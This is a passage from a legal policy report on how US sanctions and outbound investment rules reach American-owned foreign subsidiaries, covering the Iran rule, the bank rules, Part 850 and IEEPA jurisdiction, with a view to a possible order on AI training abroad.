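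On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement. OFAC revoked the license on June 27 and gave companies until November 4 to wind down the business it had allowed. The ban came back without a new statute or regulation because section 560.215 had remained in force throughout. Section 218 had also remained in force, but its command to the president did not stop OFAC from licensing the trade, and Executive Order 13628 had expressly allowed for licenses.

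A president can thus switch the Iran rule off and on by changing a license. That helps in bargaining with a foreign government but makes compliance harder. Business with Iran that was lawful when an American company bought a foreign firm can become unlawful two years later, and the American company has to make sure the firm's sales staff know.

### Why does the American parent pay?

In section 218, Congress made the American parent liable for civil penalties for its subsidiary's violation as if the parent had committed it, and Executive Order 13846 repeats this rule. The requirement to act "knowingly" applies to the subsidiary, so the parent can owe a penalty even if nobody at headquarters knew about the sale.

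The penalty falls on the parent largely for practical reasons. The parent has bank accounts and property in the United States, and if it does not pay, the Justice Department can sue it in federal court. The subsidiary may have no assets there, and a foreign court is unlikely to enforce an American penalty for conduct that its own law allows. The parent also appoints the subsidiary's managers, so the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to supervise them.

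The subsidiary is also formally liable, because the regulations allow a civil penalty against any person who violates them, and settlements sometimes cover both companies. Criminal liability is narrower because it requires willfulness and section 218 extended only civil penalties to the parent. To convict the parent, prosecutors would have to show that its own people willfully took part.

The usual IEEPA civil maximum applies to the parent. In September 2026 OFAC gathered its penalty procedures into new Sanctions Penalties Regulations, and it plans to delete more than 100 older subparts that cover the same procedures, according to the agency's notice in Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026). The penalty amounts did not change.

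Few companies pay anything near the maximum. In August 2026, Rice Lake Weighing Systems, a Wisconsin maker of scales, settled with OFAC, which found that the company's Italian subsidiary had filled eight orders for Iran worth about $121,527 in total (OFAC, 2026). The maximum was eight times the $377,700 limit for a single violation, or a little over $3 million. Because Rice Lake had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious, OFAC started from half the value of the goods, or $60,764. Rice Lake paid that amount, about 2% of the maximum.

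If Rice Lake had kept quiet and OFAC had found out, the starting point for its penalty would have come from a schedule based on the size of each violation. Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), an explanation of the new regulations written by the AI model Claude, gives the example of a $5,000 sale. The starting point is $10,000 if the company stays silent and $2,500 if it comes forward. In egregious cases, it is the statutory maximum, or half of that after a voluntary disclosure. A company that discovers Iranian sales at a subsidiary therefore has a strong reason to report them.

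### Can a parent make its subsidiary comply?

In several published cases, the American parent had told its subsidiary to stop dealing with Iran, but the subsidiary continued.

| American parent and foreign subsidiary | Violations | Penalty | Amount | Years from last violation to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollmorgen; Elsim (Turkey) | July 2013 to July 2015 | February 2019 | $13,381 | about 3.5 |
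| Stanley Black & Decker; Guoqiang Tools (China) | June 2013 to December 2014 | March 2019 | $1,869,144 | about 4 |
| Berkshire Hathaway; Iscar Turkey | December 2012 to January 2016 | October 2020 | $4,144,651 | nearly 5 |
| 3M; 3M East (Switzerland) | September 2016 to September 2018 | September 2023 | $9,618,477 | 5 |
| Rice Lake; Dini Argeo (Italy) | June 2019 to November 2021 | August 2026 | $60,764 | nearly 5 |

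Kollmorgen, a motor maker based in Virginia, probably did the most to prevent violations. After it bought Elsim, it banned sales to Iran, trained Elsim's staff and made senior managers certify that they were obeying. The managers still sent technicians to Iran and hid the trips by having employees record them as vacation. Kollmorgen found out when an Elsim employee used its ethics hotline. OFAC asked for only $13,381 and sanctioned the manager it held responsible. Sanctioning a manager directly is unusual, but it gets around the problem that a manager in Turkey may not care much about a penalty on a company in Virginia.

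In 2013, Stanley Black & Decker bought 60% of Guoqiang, a Chinese toolmaker, on the condition that it stop selling to Iran. Guoqiang's managers agreed in writing, but Stanley did not check afterward whether they complied. Within weeks, Guoqiang was shipping to Iran again, using false shipping papers and trading companies in the United Arab Emirates and China. It sent or tried to send 23 shipments worth about $3.2 million.

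Berkshire Hathaway owned Iscar Turkey, a distributor of cutting tools, through a chain of foreign companies, and OFAC still applied the Iran rule. Every company in the chain was wholly owned, so the case doesn't settle the 36% example. Berkshire had sent its subsidiaries instructions about the new ban, but Iscar Turkey's managers sold about $383,000 of tools to a Turkish distributor they knew was supplying Iran, and used private email accounts and false customer names to hide the sales.

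While General License H was in force, 3M's Swiss subsidiary sold reflective sheeting for license plates through a German reseller to an Iranian company controlled by Iran's police. Much other trade with Iran was legal, but the license excluded the police, so these sales were illegal. They led to the largest penalty in the table, and the case suggests that a rule with a broad exception can be harder to follow than a flat ban.

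Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment, had a similar problem with its Finnish subsidiary, Anite, in 2016. Anite's staff worked around an instruction to stop all Iranian business. General License H was in force but did not cover their re-exports to Iran. Keysight eventually dismissed the employees and paid $473,157 to settle the charges, according to Mondaq's *Manufacturer Settles OFAC Charges for Violations of Iran Sanctions*.

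The problem at Rice Lake seems to have been misunderstanding as much as disobedience. Rice Lake bought Dini Argeo in November 2016, when General License H allowed Dini's sales to an Iranian customer, Pandtec. On August 8, 2018, Rice Lake's import and export coordinator emailed Dini's general manager in English that such sales were now forbidden, and pasted in part of the regulations. Rice Lake did not translate or explain them.

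Dini stopped selling directly to Iran, but from 2019 it sold to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates that it knew would send the goods on. Its staff apparently didn't realize that this was also illegal, even though Pandtec employees kept sending them technical questions with Iran in the signature of every email. The coordinator's email had forbidden dealings with any Iranian citizen "no matter where located", which is stricter than the rule, but it hadn't made clear that indirect sales were banned too. Rice Lake learned of the sales from a tip in late 2021, ordered Dini to stop supplying the distributor, and reported itself.

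Other cases also involved goods that reached Iran through the Gulf. Dale (2023) reported in *Compliance Week* that Construction Specialties, a New Jersey building materials company, agreed to pay more than $660,000 after its affiliate in the United Arab Emirates imported American materials and re-exported them to Iran. In July 2025 Harman, a Connecticut audio company, agreed to pay $1.4 million over sales from 2018 to 2020. A Dubai distributor had diverted about $148,000 of Harman products to Iran with help from sales staff in Britain (Nicodemus, 2025). Both companies might have been liable even without the Iran rule, because older provisions restrict sending American goods to Iran through third countries.

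These cases probably make parents look weaker than they are. Even Dini ended its direct sales when told to. OFAC publishes no penalty notice when a subsidiary obeys an instruction to leave Iran, and it announces few penalties of any kind. It published 14 across all its programs in 2025 and had published five in 2026 when Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) appeared. Many other American-owned companies may have left Iran in 2013 without incident.

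The cases show that instructions alone often fail, most easily when local managers want the business and can hide it behind a distributor. The parents could stop the sales once they knew about them, but finding out took years in some cases and usually depended on an informer.

The penalties came later still, between about three and a half and five years after the last violation. OFAC penalized Berkshire Hathaway nearly eight years after the first unlawful sale. The threat of a penalty may deter a company that expects OFAC to notice, but the penalty itself doesn't interrupt the conduct. If a subsidiary carried out a forbidden training run, the model would be finished long before OFAC imposed a penalty.

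### The Cuba and Iran rules compared

The two rules differ on most of the details.

| | Cuba rule | Iran rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | TWEA, with later Cuba statutes | IEEPA and section 218 |
| Meaning of "owned or controlled" | Not defined | Half the equity, a board majority, or other control |
| Knowledge needed for a civil violation | None | Actual knowledge or reason to know, on the subsidiary's part |
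| Licenses for subsidiaries | The 1992 act bars nearly all | OFAC may issue them, and opened most trade from 2016 to 2018 |
| Civil maximum per violation | $111,308 | $377,700 or twice the transaction's value |
| Who is liable | The subsidiary; parents have also paid in settlements | The subsidiary, and by statute its American parent |
| Hearing before a penalty becomes final | Before an administrative law judge | None, but the company can sue in federal court |

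The Cuba rule is the stricter ban, and a president has little power to relax it for subsidiaries, but the Iran rule carries heavier penalties.

The Iran rule is the closer model for a new program under IEEPA. It has a usable definition of control, holds the American parent liable for its subsidiary's violations, and lets the government adjust the ban through licenses. But Congress both ordered that ban and made the parent liable. A president acting without Congress could copy the wording of section 560.215 but would need another legal basis for holding the parent liable.

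## What other methods has the US used to reach foreign affiliates?

Two years before it ordered the Iran rule, Congress used a much narrower ban that covered only companies belonging to US banks and other financial institutions. It used the same method against North Korea in 2019. The outbound investment rules, which began with a 2023 executive order on Chinese technology, make the American parent responsible for stopping certain deals by its foreign company, but place no ban on the foreign company itself.

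### Rules for companies that US banks own

In early 2010 a US bank's London subsidiary could still do business with Iran if no American took part. Section 104(d) of that year's Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act gave the Treasury 90 days to write a ban for any person owned or controlled by a US financial institution. The ban prohibited them from knowingly dealing with, or benefiting, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests. It also covered the Guards' agents and affiliates if the United States had frozen their property under IEEPA. OFAC issued the ban on August 16, 2010, in the first version of its *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations*, where it is now section 561.202.

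Section 561.202 applies only if the parent is a financial institution, but the subsidiary can be in any business. If a New York bank owns a London bank and a Frankfurt truck-leasing firm, the section binds both. It does not bind the Delaware software company's Irish subsidiary.

The list of forbidden customers is also short. Between 2010 and 2012, US law barred the London bank from knowingly handling a payment for a construction company that belonged to the Guards, but the bank could still handle a payment in pounds for a pistachio exporter with no ties to the Guards. OFAC marks the relevant names on its public sanctions list, though it can also freeze the property of companies not on the list.

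If the London bank breaks the ban, the New York bank faces IEEPA's civil penalties only when it "knew or should have known" of the violation, according to eCFR's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2012). The Iran rule sets no such condition for the parent. Under the bank test, Kollmorgen could fairly have argued that it owed nothing, because its Turkish managers hid their Iranian business from it.

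The Iran rule now covers most of the same conduct, and TURBOFAC's *Prohibitions on persons owned or controlled by U.S. financial institutions* (2012) raises the question of whether section 561.202 has become redundant. The section probably still has some effect, because the Iran rule covers dealings with Iranian parties, while section 561.202 also forbids "benefitting" the Guards, which may include help that passes through a company with no Iranian owners. It also has its own licensing, so a license under the main Iran regulations does not authorize a dealing that section 561.202 forbids.

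The same regulations contain a secondary sanction for foreign banks, whoever owns them. If a German bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for the Guards, the Treasury can order US banks to close or restrict the correspondent accounts it needs for dollar payments. The bank has broken no US prohibition and owes no fine, but losing access to dollars may well be worse than a fine for a large bank.

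Congress reused the bank method in section 7121 of the defense law for fiscal 2020, which it passed in December 2019. The resulting rule, section 510.214, bars foreign companies that US financial institutions own or control from knowingly dealing, directly or indirectly, with the North Korean government or with persons the United States has sanctioned over North Korea. OFAC later added a warning to 490 entries on its sanctions list to show subsidiaries' staff which names the section covered (Buckley's *OFAC clarifies North Korea SDNs*).

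The American bank is worse off here than under the 2010 rule. It faces civil penalties if a company it owns or controls violates the ban, tries to, or causes someone else to do so. The note on penalties in FindLaw's *Prohibitions on persons owned or controlled by U.S. financial institutions* does not make liability depend on what the bank knew.

Outside these bans, the London bank has the same freedom as any other American-owned foreign company. Section 510.214 does not stop the Irish software company from selling to a ministry in Pyongyang, because the software company's parent is not a financial institution. European sanctions would probably stop that sale, and the company would also risk US secondary sanctions.

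Steptoe's *Under Congressional Mandate, OFAC Asserts Jurisdiction Under North Korea Sanctions Regulations* notes that applying sanctions to foreign subsidiaries has long been among the most controversial features of US policy, which may be why Congress kept both bans so narrow. That narrowness would suit an order on AI training, because a drafter could replace "U.S. financial institution" with "AI developer or cloud provider" and leave other American businesses abroad alone. But Congress required both bank rules and the Iran rule. The main case of a president using IEEPA to bind foreign subsidiaries without such a requirement is the 1979 freeze of Iranian assets.

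### A duty on the parent

President Biden acted without a specific order from Congress on August 9, 2023, when he issued Executive Order 14105 under IEEPA. The order restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. It addressed both the money and the less tangible help that American investors often provide. The Treasury's Office of Investment Security wrote the regulations (31 CFR Part 850), which took effect on January 2, 2025.

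The regulations ban some investments and require the investor to notify the Treasury of others. They cover investments in companies in or connected to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, including share purchases, joint ventures and some new operations there. In general, they apply only if the investor knew, or had reason to know, what kind of business it was investing in.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* binds US persons directly. It reaches their foreign subsidiaries through a parent-duty rule, which binds only the American parent but makes it responsible for preventing certain acts by the subsidiary. The parent must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by its controlled foreign entity that the rules would forbid to a US person. It must also notify the Treasury of any deal by the subsidiary that the parent would have to report if it made the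 deal itself.

Suppose the Irish software company wants to buy a fifth of a Shanghai AI laboratory in which its Delaware parent may not invest. The Irish company can sign the contract without breaking the investment ban, because the ban does not apply to it. The Delaware company, however, has to try to stop the purchase. If the Irish directors go ahead, the Treasury will look at what the parent did to prevent it. The parent may owe a penalty if it did little, but if it did everything it reasonably could, possibly nobody will owe one, and the Irish company keeps its shares.

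### More than half the votes

Section 850.206 defines a controlled foreign entity as one organized under foreign law that has a US person as its "parent". A parent is a person that directly or indirectly holds more than 50% of the entity's voting interest or of the voting power of its board. An entity's general partner or managing member also counts as a parent, as does the investment adviser of a pooled investment fund. These additions matter because many investments in technology companies go through funds whose managers own very little of them.

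Part 850's test is narrower than the Iran rule's. The Iran rule covers the Delaware company's joint venture in Lyon, in which it holds exactly half, but Part 850 normally would not. It also would not normally cover a company in which the Delaware company held 55% of the equity by value but only 30% of the votes, unless the Delaware company controlled the board. Part 850's definition leaves out the Iran rule's broader criterion of controlling a company's "actions, policies, or personnel decisions".

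Part 850's definition of a controlled foreign entity settles how to count ownership through a chain of companies, which the Iran rule leaves uncertain. If the Delaware company owns 60% of a Dutch company that owns 60% of a Finnish one, the Dutch company is its subsidiary, so Part 850 attributes the Dutch company's whole 60% stake to the Delaware company. That makes the Finnish company a controlled foreign entity. If the Delaware company owned 40% of the Dutch company, Part 850 would count its indirect stake in the Finnish company in proportion, as 24%, and the Finnish company would be outside the rule.

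### What counts as a reasonable step?

When a subsidiary makes a forbidden investment, section 850.302 directs the Treasury to consider five things:

- agreements on compliance between the parent and the subsidiary;
- the parent's governance or shareholder rights, and whether it used them;
- regular training and internal reporting at both companies;
- documented internal controls, which both companies review periodically; and
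- documented testing or auditing of those controls.

None of these is decisive. According to federal regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile (2024), the Treasury weighs all the facts, including whether the steps were reasonable in the circumstances.

The Iran cases suggest how this might work. Kollmorgen's training, certifications and hotline would have given it a strong defense. Stanley Black & Decker would have done badly on the last factor because it never checked its Chinese toolmaker's promise. Rice Lake's untranslated email would have helped it little.

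The standard is fairer to a careful parent than the Iran rule, which can penalize a parent for sales it did everything to prevent, but it is less effective at stopping the activity. That weakness may matter less for AI training, because a parent would find it harder to miss a run on thousands of rented chips than a few boxes of cutting tools going through a distributor. The parent also often controls the code, the budget and the computer accounts, and could withdraw them. But if a host government ordered the subsidiary to continue, the parent could argue that it had taken every reasonable step and failed.

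### Computation as a legal threshold

Part 850 also offers one way to define the AI systems an order would cover. It sorts Chinese AI developers partly by the purpose of their systems and partly by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model.

| The Chinese company's AI system | Rule for a US investor |
|---|---|
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned, whatever its size |
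| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, but below the lines for a ban | Must notify the Treasury |
| Smaller, but intended for certain uses such as penetration testing (simulated hacking) or controlling robots | Must notify the Treasury |

10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would pass 10^23 operations in under three hours and reach 10^25 in about 12 days.

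These thresholds apply to the company that receives the investment. They do not limit what the American investor or its subsidiary may train, so the Irish software company could train a model of any size in Dublin without breaching Part 850. Export controls on AI models have used the same kind of threshold.

A computation threshold is easy to write down, and whoever runs the computers can fairly easily measure whether a model crosses it. An outside investor, however, has to rely on what the Chinese company discloses. The bigger problem is that a fixed threshold goes out of date, and the Treasury now proposes to abandon the thresholds.

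### The first penalty

The Treasury's first penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program concerned a foreign subsidiary. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The deal was lawful, but Amidi paid $200,000 for failing to notify the Treasury, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

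The penalty was more than twice the investment and about 53% of the $377,700 maximum. Rice Lake, which had reported its subsidiary's Iranian sales itself, paid about 2% of its maximum. The duty to notify is also stricter than the duty to take reasonable steps, because a parent must report its subsidiary's deals whether or not it tried to supervise them. It therefore needs a way to find out about them.

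The Treasury imposed the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on October 7 (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, 2026). The penalty came about 15 months after the investment, much sooner than in the Iran cases, but most training runs take far less time.

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the 21 months to October 2026. It has not published a penalty against a parent that failed to stop a subsidiary's forbidden investment, so the reasonable-steps standard remains largely untested.

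### The COINS Act and the proposed rules

On December 18, 2025, Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, in the fiscal 2026 defense law. The act added a title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industry and national security. The program had previously relied on an emergency order, which a later president could have revoked. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes giving the program a separate legal basis as one of the law's main purposes.

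The act also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the program's countries of concern, and high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to its covered technologies. It let the Treasury add more technologies itself.

Congress may also have given the Treasury more power over subsidiaries. According to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, the act authorizes bans on knowing transactions by US persons "(and their controlled foreign entities)". If so, the Treasury could forbid the subsidiary's investment directly, much as the Iran rule forbids its sales. The Treasury does not seem to have chosen to do this, since the summary of its proposed regulations, issued on October 22, 2026, refers to duties and prohibitions for "United States persons" (U.S. Treasury, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026).

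The proposal would replace the present AI tiers, which are based on use and computation, with a ban on investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's new name for an AI system (WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026)). The definition is broad enough to include agent software, drones and self-driving cars. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury dropped the thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for one benchmark to pick out the advanced models. A ban on training abroad would face the same problem, but dropping the thresholds would be a much less attractive answer there, since the ban would then cover the small models that thousands of ordinary companies train.

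The proposal also deals with companies that move their legal home to another country. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American venture capital firm's investment in Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group, the new test would cover any company that a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, and any company whose main business activity is in China. An order on AI training might need similar language, because a developer could reorganize its foreign companies to fall outside an ownership test.

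Comments on the proposal close on December 7, 2026, and the act requires final regulations by March 13, 2027. Part 850 stays in force until then, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), and the new rules will not apply retroactively.

### Russia and the ordinary limit

The United States has used none of these methods in its main sanctions on Russia, although the program expanded greatly after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The regulations bind only US persons, including their foreign branches. An April 2022 order forbids US persons from making new investments in Russia, and from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing a foreign company's investment that they could not make themselves.

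A US company's Turkish subsidiary may therefore sell software to a Russian bank whose assets the United States has frozen, subject to the usual limits and the risk of secondary sanctions. The United States probably had less need to bind subsidiaries directly because the European Union, Britain and Japan were imposing their own sanctions, which American-owned companies there had to obey as local firms.

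### The methods compared

| Method | Who is bound | Ownership test | Knowledge required for a civil penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, such as Russia | US persons, including foreign branches | None | None | The US person |
| Cuba rule | US persons and the foreign companies they own or control | Ownership or control, undefined | None | The subsidiary; parents have also paid in settlements |
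| Iran rule | Foreign companies that US persons own or control | Half the equity, a board majority, or other control | The subsidiary knew or had reason to know | The subsidiary and its US parent |
| Iran bank rule, section 561.202 | Companies that US financial institutions own or control | Ownership or control, with no percentage in the section | The subsidiary acted knowingly, and the US bank knew or should have known | The US bank |
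| North Korea bank rule, section 510.214 | Foreign companies that US financial institutions own or control | Ownership or control, with no percentage in the section | The subsidiary acted knowingly; no condition for the US bank | The US bank, and possibly the subsidiary |
| Parent-duty rule, Part 850 | The US parent only | More than half the votes or board power, or a role as general partner, managing member or fund adviser | Knowledge, or reason to know, of the target's business | The US parent, if it did not take all reasonable steps or did not notify |

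## Does IEEPA let a president bind foreign subsidiaries without a new law?

IEEPA probably lets a president bind foreign subsidiaries without a new law, at least where Americans plainly own them, but no court seems to have ruled on the point. Congress ordered the Iran rule and both bank rules, so none of them shows what a president may do alone. The powers in section 203 of *Public Law 95-223* (1977), now 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1), cover acts "by any person, or with respect to any property," if that person or property is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the answer depends on that last phrase.

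The dispute is whether the Delaware software company's Irish subsidiary is a person subject to US jurisdiction under IEEPA because Americans own it. If so, a president could copy the ownership test from the Iran rule into an executive order. If not, the order could bind only US persons, as most sanctions do.

Congress did not define "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" in IEEPA. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers anyone in the United States, plus American citizens and companies formed under American law, wherever they are. On a broad reading, it also covers foreign companies owned by Americans.

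### What the phrase meant before 1977

IEEPA took the jurisdiction phrase from TWEA. The original 1917 version of TWEA's main economic power, which Casey and colleagues reproduce, covered transactions by "any person within the United States". Congress replaced that wording with the jurisdiction phrase in December 1941. The change must have extended the power to some people or companies outside the country, but possibly only to American citizens and the overseas branches of American companies.

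The Treasury read the Trading With the Enemy Act more widely, and its Cuba rule had covered American-owned foreign companies since 1963. Congress knew about this kind of reading when it wrote IEEPA. The House Committee on International Relations report *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977) listed the controls then in force under the old act. One of them stopped anyone "within the United States" from buying strategic goods in a foreign country for shipment to a Communist one, and the report noted that the Treasury had defined that phrase to include foreign subsidiaries.

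The committee wrote that the new act's grant of power "basically parallels" the old one, and listed four powers it had left out, including power over purely domestic transactions. Power over foreign subsidiaries was not on the list. President Carter called the law "largely procedural" when he signed it, and Bowman (1978) concluded in *Presidential Emergency Powers Related to International Economic Transactions* that Congress had redefined the president's power without changing its substance.

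Still, the committee let the existing TWEA embargoes continue "without either endorsing or disclaiming them". In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause preserving the Cuba program kept the president's authority over Cuban transactions, not just the restrictions in force in 1977. The ruling protects the Cuba rule under TWEA, but it does not show that Congress wanted presidents to write similar rules under IEEPA.

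### The same words in the same law

Better evidence comes from another part of the 1977 law. Before that law, the Export Administration Act, the ordinary export control statute, let the president restrict only exports from the United States. The government had to rely on TWEA to stop an American-owned factory in Belgium from selling Belgian machines to the Soviet Union.

Congress moved that control into the export statute. Section 301 of the 1977 law, titled "Authority to regulate extraterritorial exports", extended the statute to goods under US jurisdiction and to goods "exported by any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The House committee explained that the amendment would allow control over goods and technology of non-American origin exported by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

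Section 301 does not mention subsidiaries. The Belgian machines are not American goods, so the section can cover their sale only if the Belgian company that owns the factory is a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Judges usually presume that a phrase means the same thing throughout an act. If this one includes American-owned foreign companies in section 301, it should also include them in section 203, which contains IEEPA's powers.

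A skeptic could argue from the same passage of the committee's report that Congress deliberately took subsidiaries out of emergency law. The committee wrote that control over subsidiaries' exports was "neither a wartime nor an emergency authority" and belonged in the export statute.

The Senate Banking Committee, which also reported on the bill, said that controls of this kind "could be implemented in future emergencies" under IEEPA (quoted in Harris and Bialos 1985, *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*). This may be consistent with the House committee's view. The House committee wanted routine control of subsidiaries to rest on an ordinary statute, and the Senate committee expected a president to have the power in an emergency as well. Both were writing about exports, however, and neither considered an order to stop a subsidiary from doing something within its own country.

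A footnote in the official compilation *IEEPA (P.L. 95–223)* (2010) records that Congress repeated the jurisdiction phrase when it amended section 203 in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. By then the Treasury had been applying the phrase to subsidiaries under IEEPA for nearly 22 years. But the amendment only moved the words to make room for a new power to confiscate property, so it is weak evidence that Congress had considered subsidiaries.

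### The Iranian freeze of 1979

President Carter, the first president to use IEEPA, also used it to bind foreign subsidiaries. On November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, he froze the Iranian government's property. OFAC published its regulations the next day, less than two years after IEEPA became law.

Section 535.329 of those regulations defines a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to include any organization, "wheresoever organized or doing business", that Americans own or control. The wording closely follows the Cuba rule but is slightly wider, because it also counts owners who are merely within the United States. No statute had required President Carter to include these companies.

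The freeze mainly affected banks. If a New York bank's London subsidiary held dollars for Iran's central bank, it could not pay them out. The same was true of the overseas branches of American banks, which held much more Iranian money. Subsidiaries in other businesses could not release any Iranian government property they held, such as an advance payment on a contract.

OFAC made exceptions for firms abroad. Section 535.566 of its *Iranian Assets Control Regulations* unblocked foreign-currency deposits held by American-owned foreign firms, so the London subsidiary could pay out Iran's sterling but not its dollars. Section 535.902 dealt with set-offs, in which a firm subtracts what Iran owes it from what it owes Iran.

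The largest exception came in April 1980, when President Carter banned most trade with Iran in Executive Order 12205. The order exempted companies organized and doing business under foreign law, unless they were banks. It therefore didn't stop a machine-tool maker in West Germany from selling to Iran, even if its American parent was barred from doing so. The Cuba program had made much the same distinction between banks and other subsidiaries until 1975.

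This is a good legal precedent for the government. The executive branch interpreted IEEPA's phrase to cover foreign subsidiaries almost as soon as it had the chance. The trade order described the exempt companies as persons subject to US jurisdiction, so exempting them was President Carter's choice, not a concession that he lacked power over them.

The freeze is a weak practical precedent. It required subsidiaries to hold on to certain money and other property that belonged to a hostile government, but it did not require them to close a factory or give up a line of business. The trade exemption also gave most of them little reason to sue. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's use of IEEPA to cancel private claims on frozen Iranian property, but that case was not about subsidiaries.

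### The boycott rules

IEEPA has also supported a rule that binds foreign subsidiaries, and has done so for much longer than the hostage crisis lasted. Since the late 1970s, the Commerce Department has restricted American companies' participation in foreign boycotts of friendly countries, mainly the Arab boycott of Israel. The rule's definition of a US person includes foreign subsidiaries and affiliates that are "controlled in fact" by an American company.

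These rules originally rested on the export statute, which Congress repeatedly allowed to expire. When it lapsed in October 1983 and again in March 1984, President Reagan declared an emergency and kept the Commerce Department's regulations in force under IEEPA. Harris and Bialos argued that this was lawful, partly because the export statute and IEEPA use the same jurisdiction phrase, so a rule within the jurisdictional limits of one was also within those of the other.

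The export statute lapsed again for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, and presidents again used IEEPA to keep export rules in force. So for about two decades, the government maintained a rule under IEEPA that bound foreign companies because Americans controlled them.

The example has two weaknesses. First, the boycott rules apply only to a company's activities in US commerce, so they usually wouldn't cover a German subsidiary trading with other German companies. Second, Congress had ordered the rules. The House committee had said in 1977 that IEEPA could keep the export regulations in force during a lapse in the export statute, so presidents were preserving a policy that Congress had chosen, whereas a president who banned AI training at foreign subsidiaries would be making a new one.

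### Why did Congress keep passing laws?

Opponents of such an order can point to laws that Congress later passed on foreign subsidiaries, in 1992 for Cuba, in 2010 and 2012 for Iran, and in 2019 for North Korea. They can argue that these laws would have been unnecessary if presidents could already bind those companies under IEEPA.

The 1992 law doesn't help this argument. It barred OFAC from licensing most subsidiaries' trade with Cuba, which made sense only because the regulations already forbade that trade. It also concerned TWEA, under which the government's authority over subsidiaries was much older.

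The other three laws are better evidence, but they would also make sense if presidents had the power and weren't using it. From 1995 to 2012, three presidents let American-owned foreign companies trade with Iran. Congress disagreed with that policy and, in section 218, ordered President Obama to change it. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has often directed presidents to use their IEEPA powers to impose sanctions, including some they could undoubtedly have imposed on their own. Section 218 also made the parent company liable, which may have required a statute.

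Presidents' own restraint seems more significant. Most IEEPA programs, including the main ones against Russia, bind only US persons. The Cuba rule had repeatedly caused disputes with friendly governments, which gave presidents a diplomatic reason to hold back, but it's hard for outsiders to tell whether presidents left subsidiaries alone for that reason or because of legal doubts. A judge already skeptical of the order could treat nearly five decades of mostly narrow programs as a sign that IEEPA does not ordinarily extend to companies organized abroad.

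### Who decides what "jurisdiction" means?

Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, federal courts generally accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They would no longer uphold OFAC's 1979 definition merely because it is reasonable.

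Courts might still give the definition weight. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that an agency's interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it close to the time of the statute and has kept to it. OFAC adopted its Iranian definition early but has rarely used it since. The Court also recognized that Congress sometimes expressly lets an agency define a term, and that judges should respect the agency's choice as long as it stays within its limits. Section 205 of IEEPA lets the president issue "regulations prescribing definitions" as necessary for exercising the act's powers.

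But the jurisdiction phrase is one of the limits on those powers, and it would not limit much if a president could define it freely. The House committee had this sort of abuse in mind. In 1941 President Roosevelt used TWEA's authority over "banking institutions" to control consumer credit by counting shops that sold durable goods on credit under that term. The committee's bill would therefore have let Congress veto any IEEPA regulation. Congress dropped the veto from the final act and kept the president's power to write definitions. That helps the government a little, but a court would surely still ask whether a definition went too far.

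Courts also presume that US statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicated that they do. IEEPA plainly covers some conduct abroad, such as that of a US citizen living in Paris, but that doesn't settle which foreign companies it covers. Congress has been much clearer in other laws. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against job discrimination did not protect an American working for a US company in Saudi Arabia, and later that year Congress amended the law to cover foreign companies that American employers control. IEEPA has no comparable sentence, so the government would have to rely mainly on section 301 and its heading about "extraterritorial exports".

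Opponents have a related argument, because American courts try not to read an ambiguous statute in a way that violates international law. *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a 1983 note in the Michigan Law Review, examined President Reagan's attempt to stop American-owned foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It found that Congress had clearly meant the export statute to cover foreign subsidiaries, but that the legal bases for doing so were "generally unsupportable" under international law. A clear statute overrides international law in an American court, so the government would need to convince the judge that IEEPA's 1977 wording was clear.

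### What the tariff ruling decided

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in two lawsuits. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize any tariffs.

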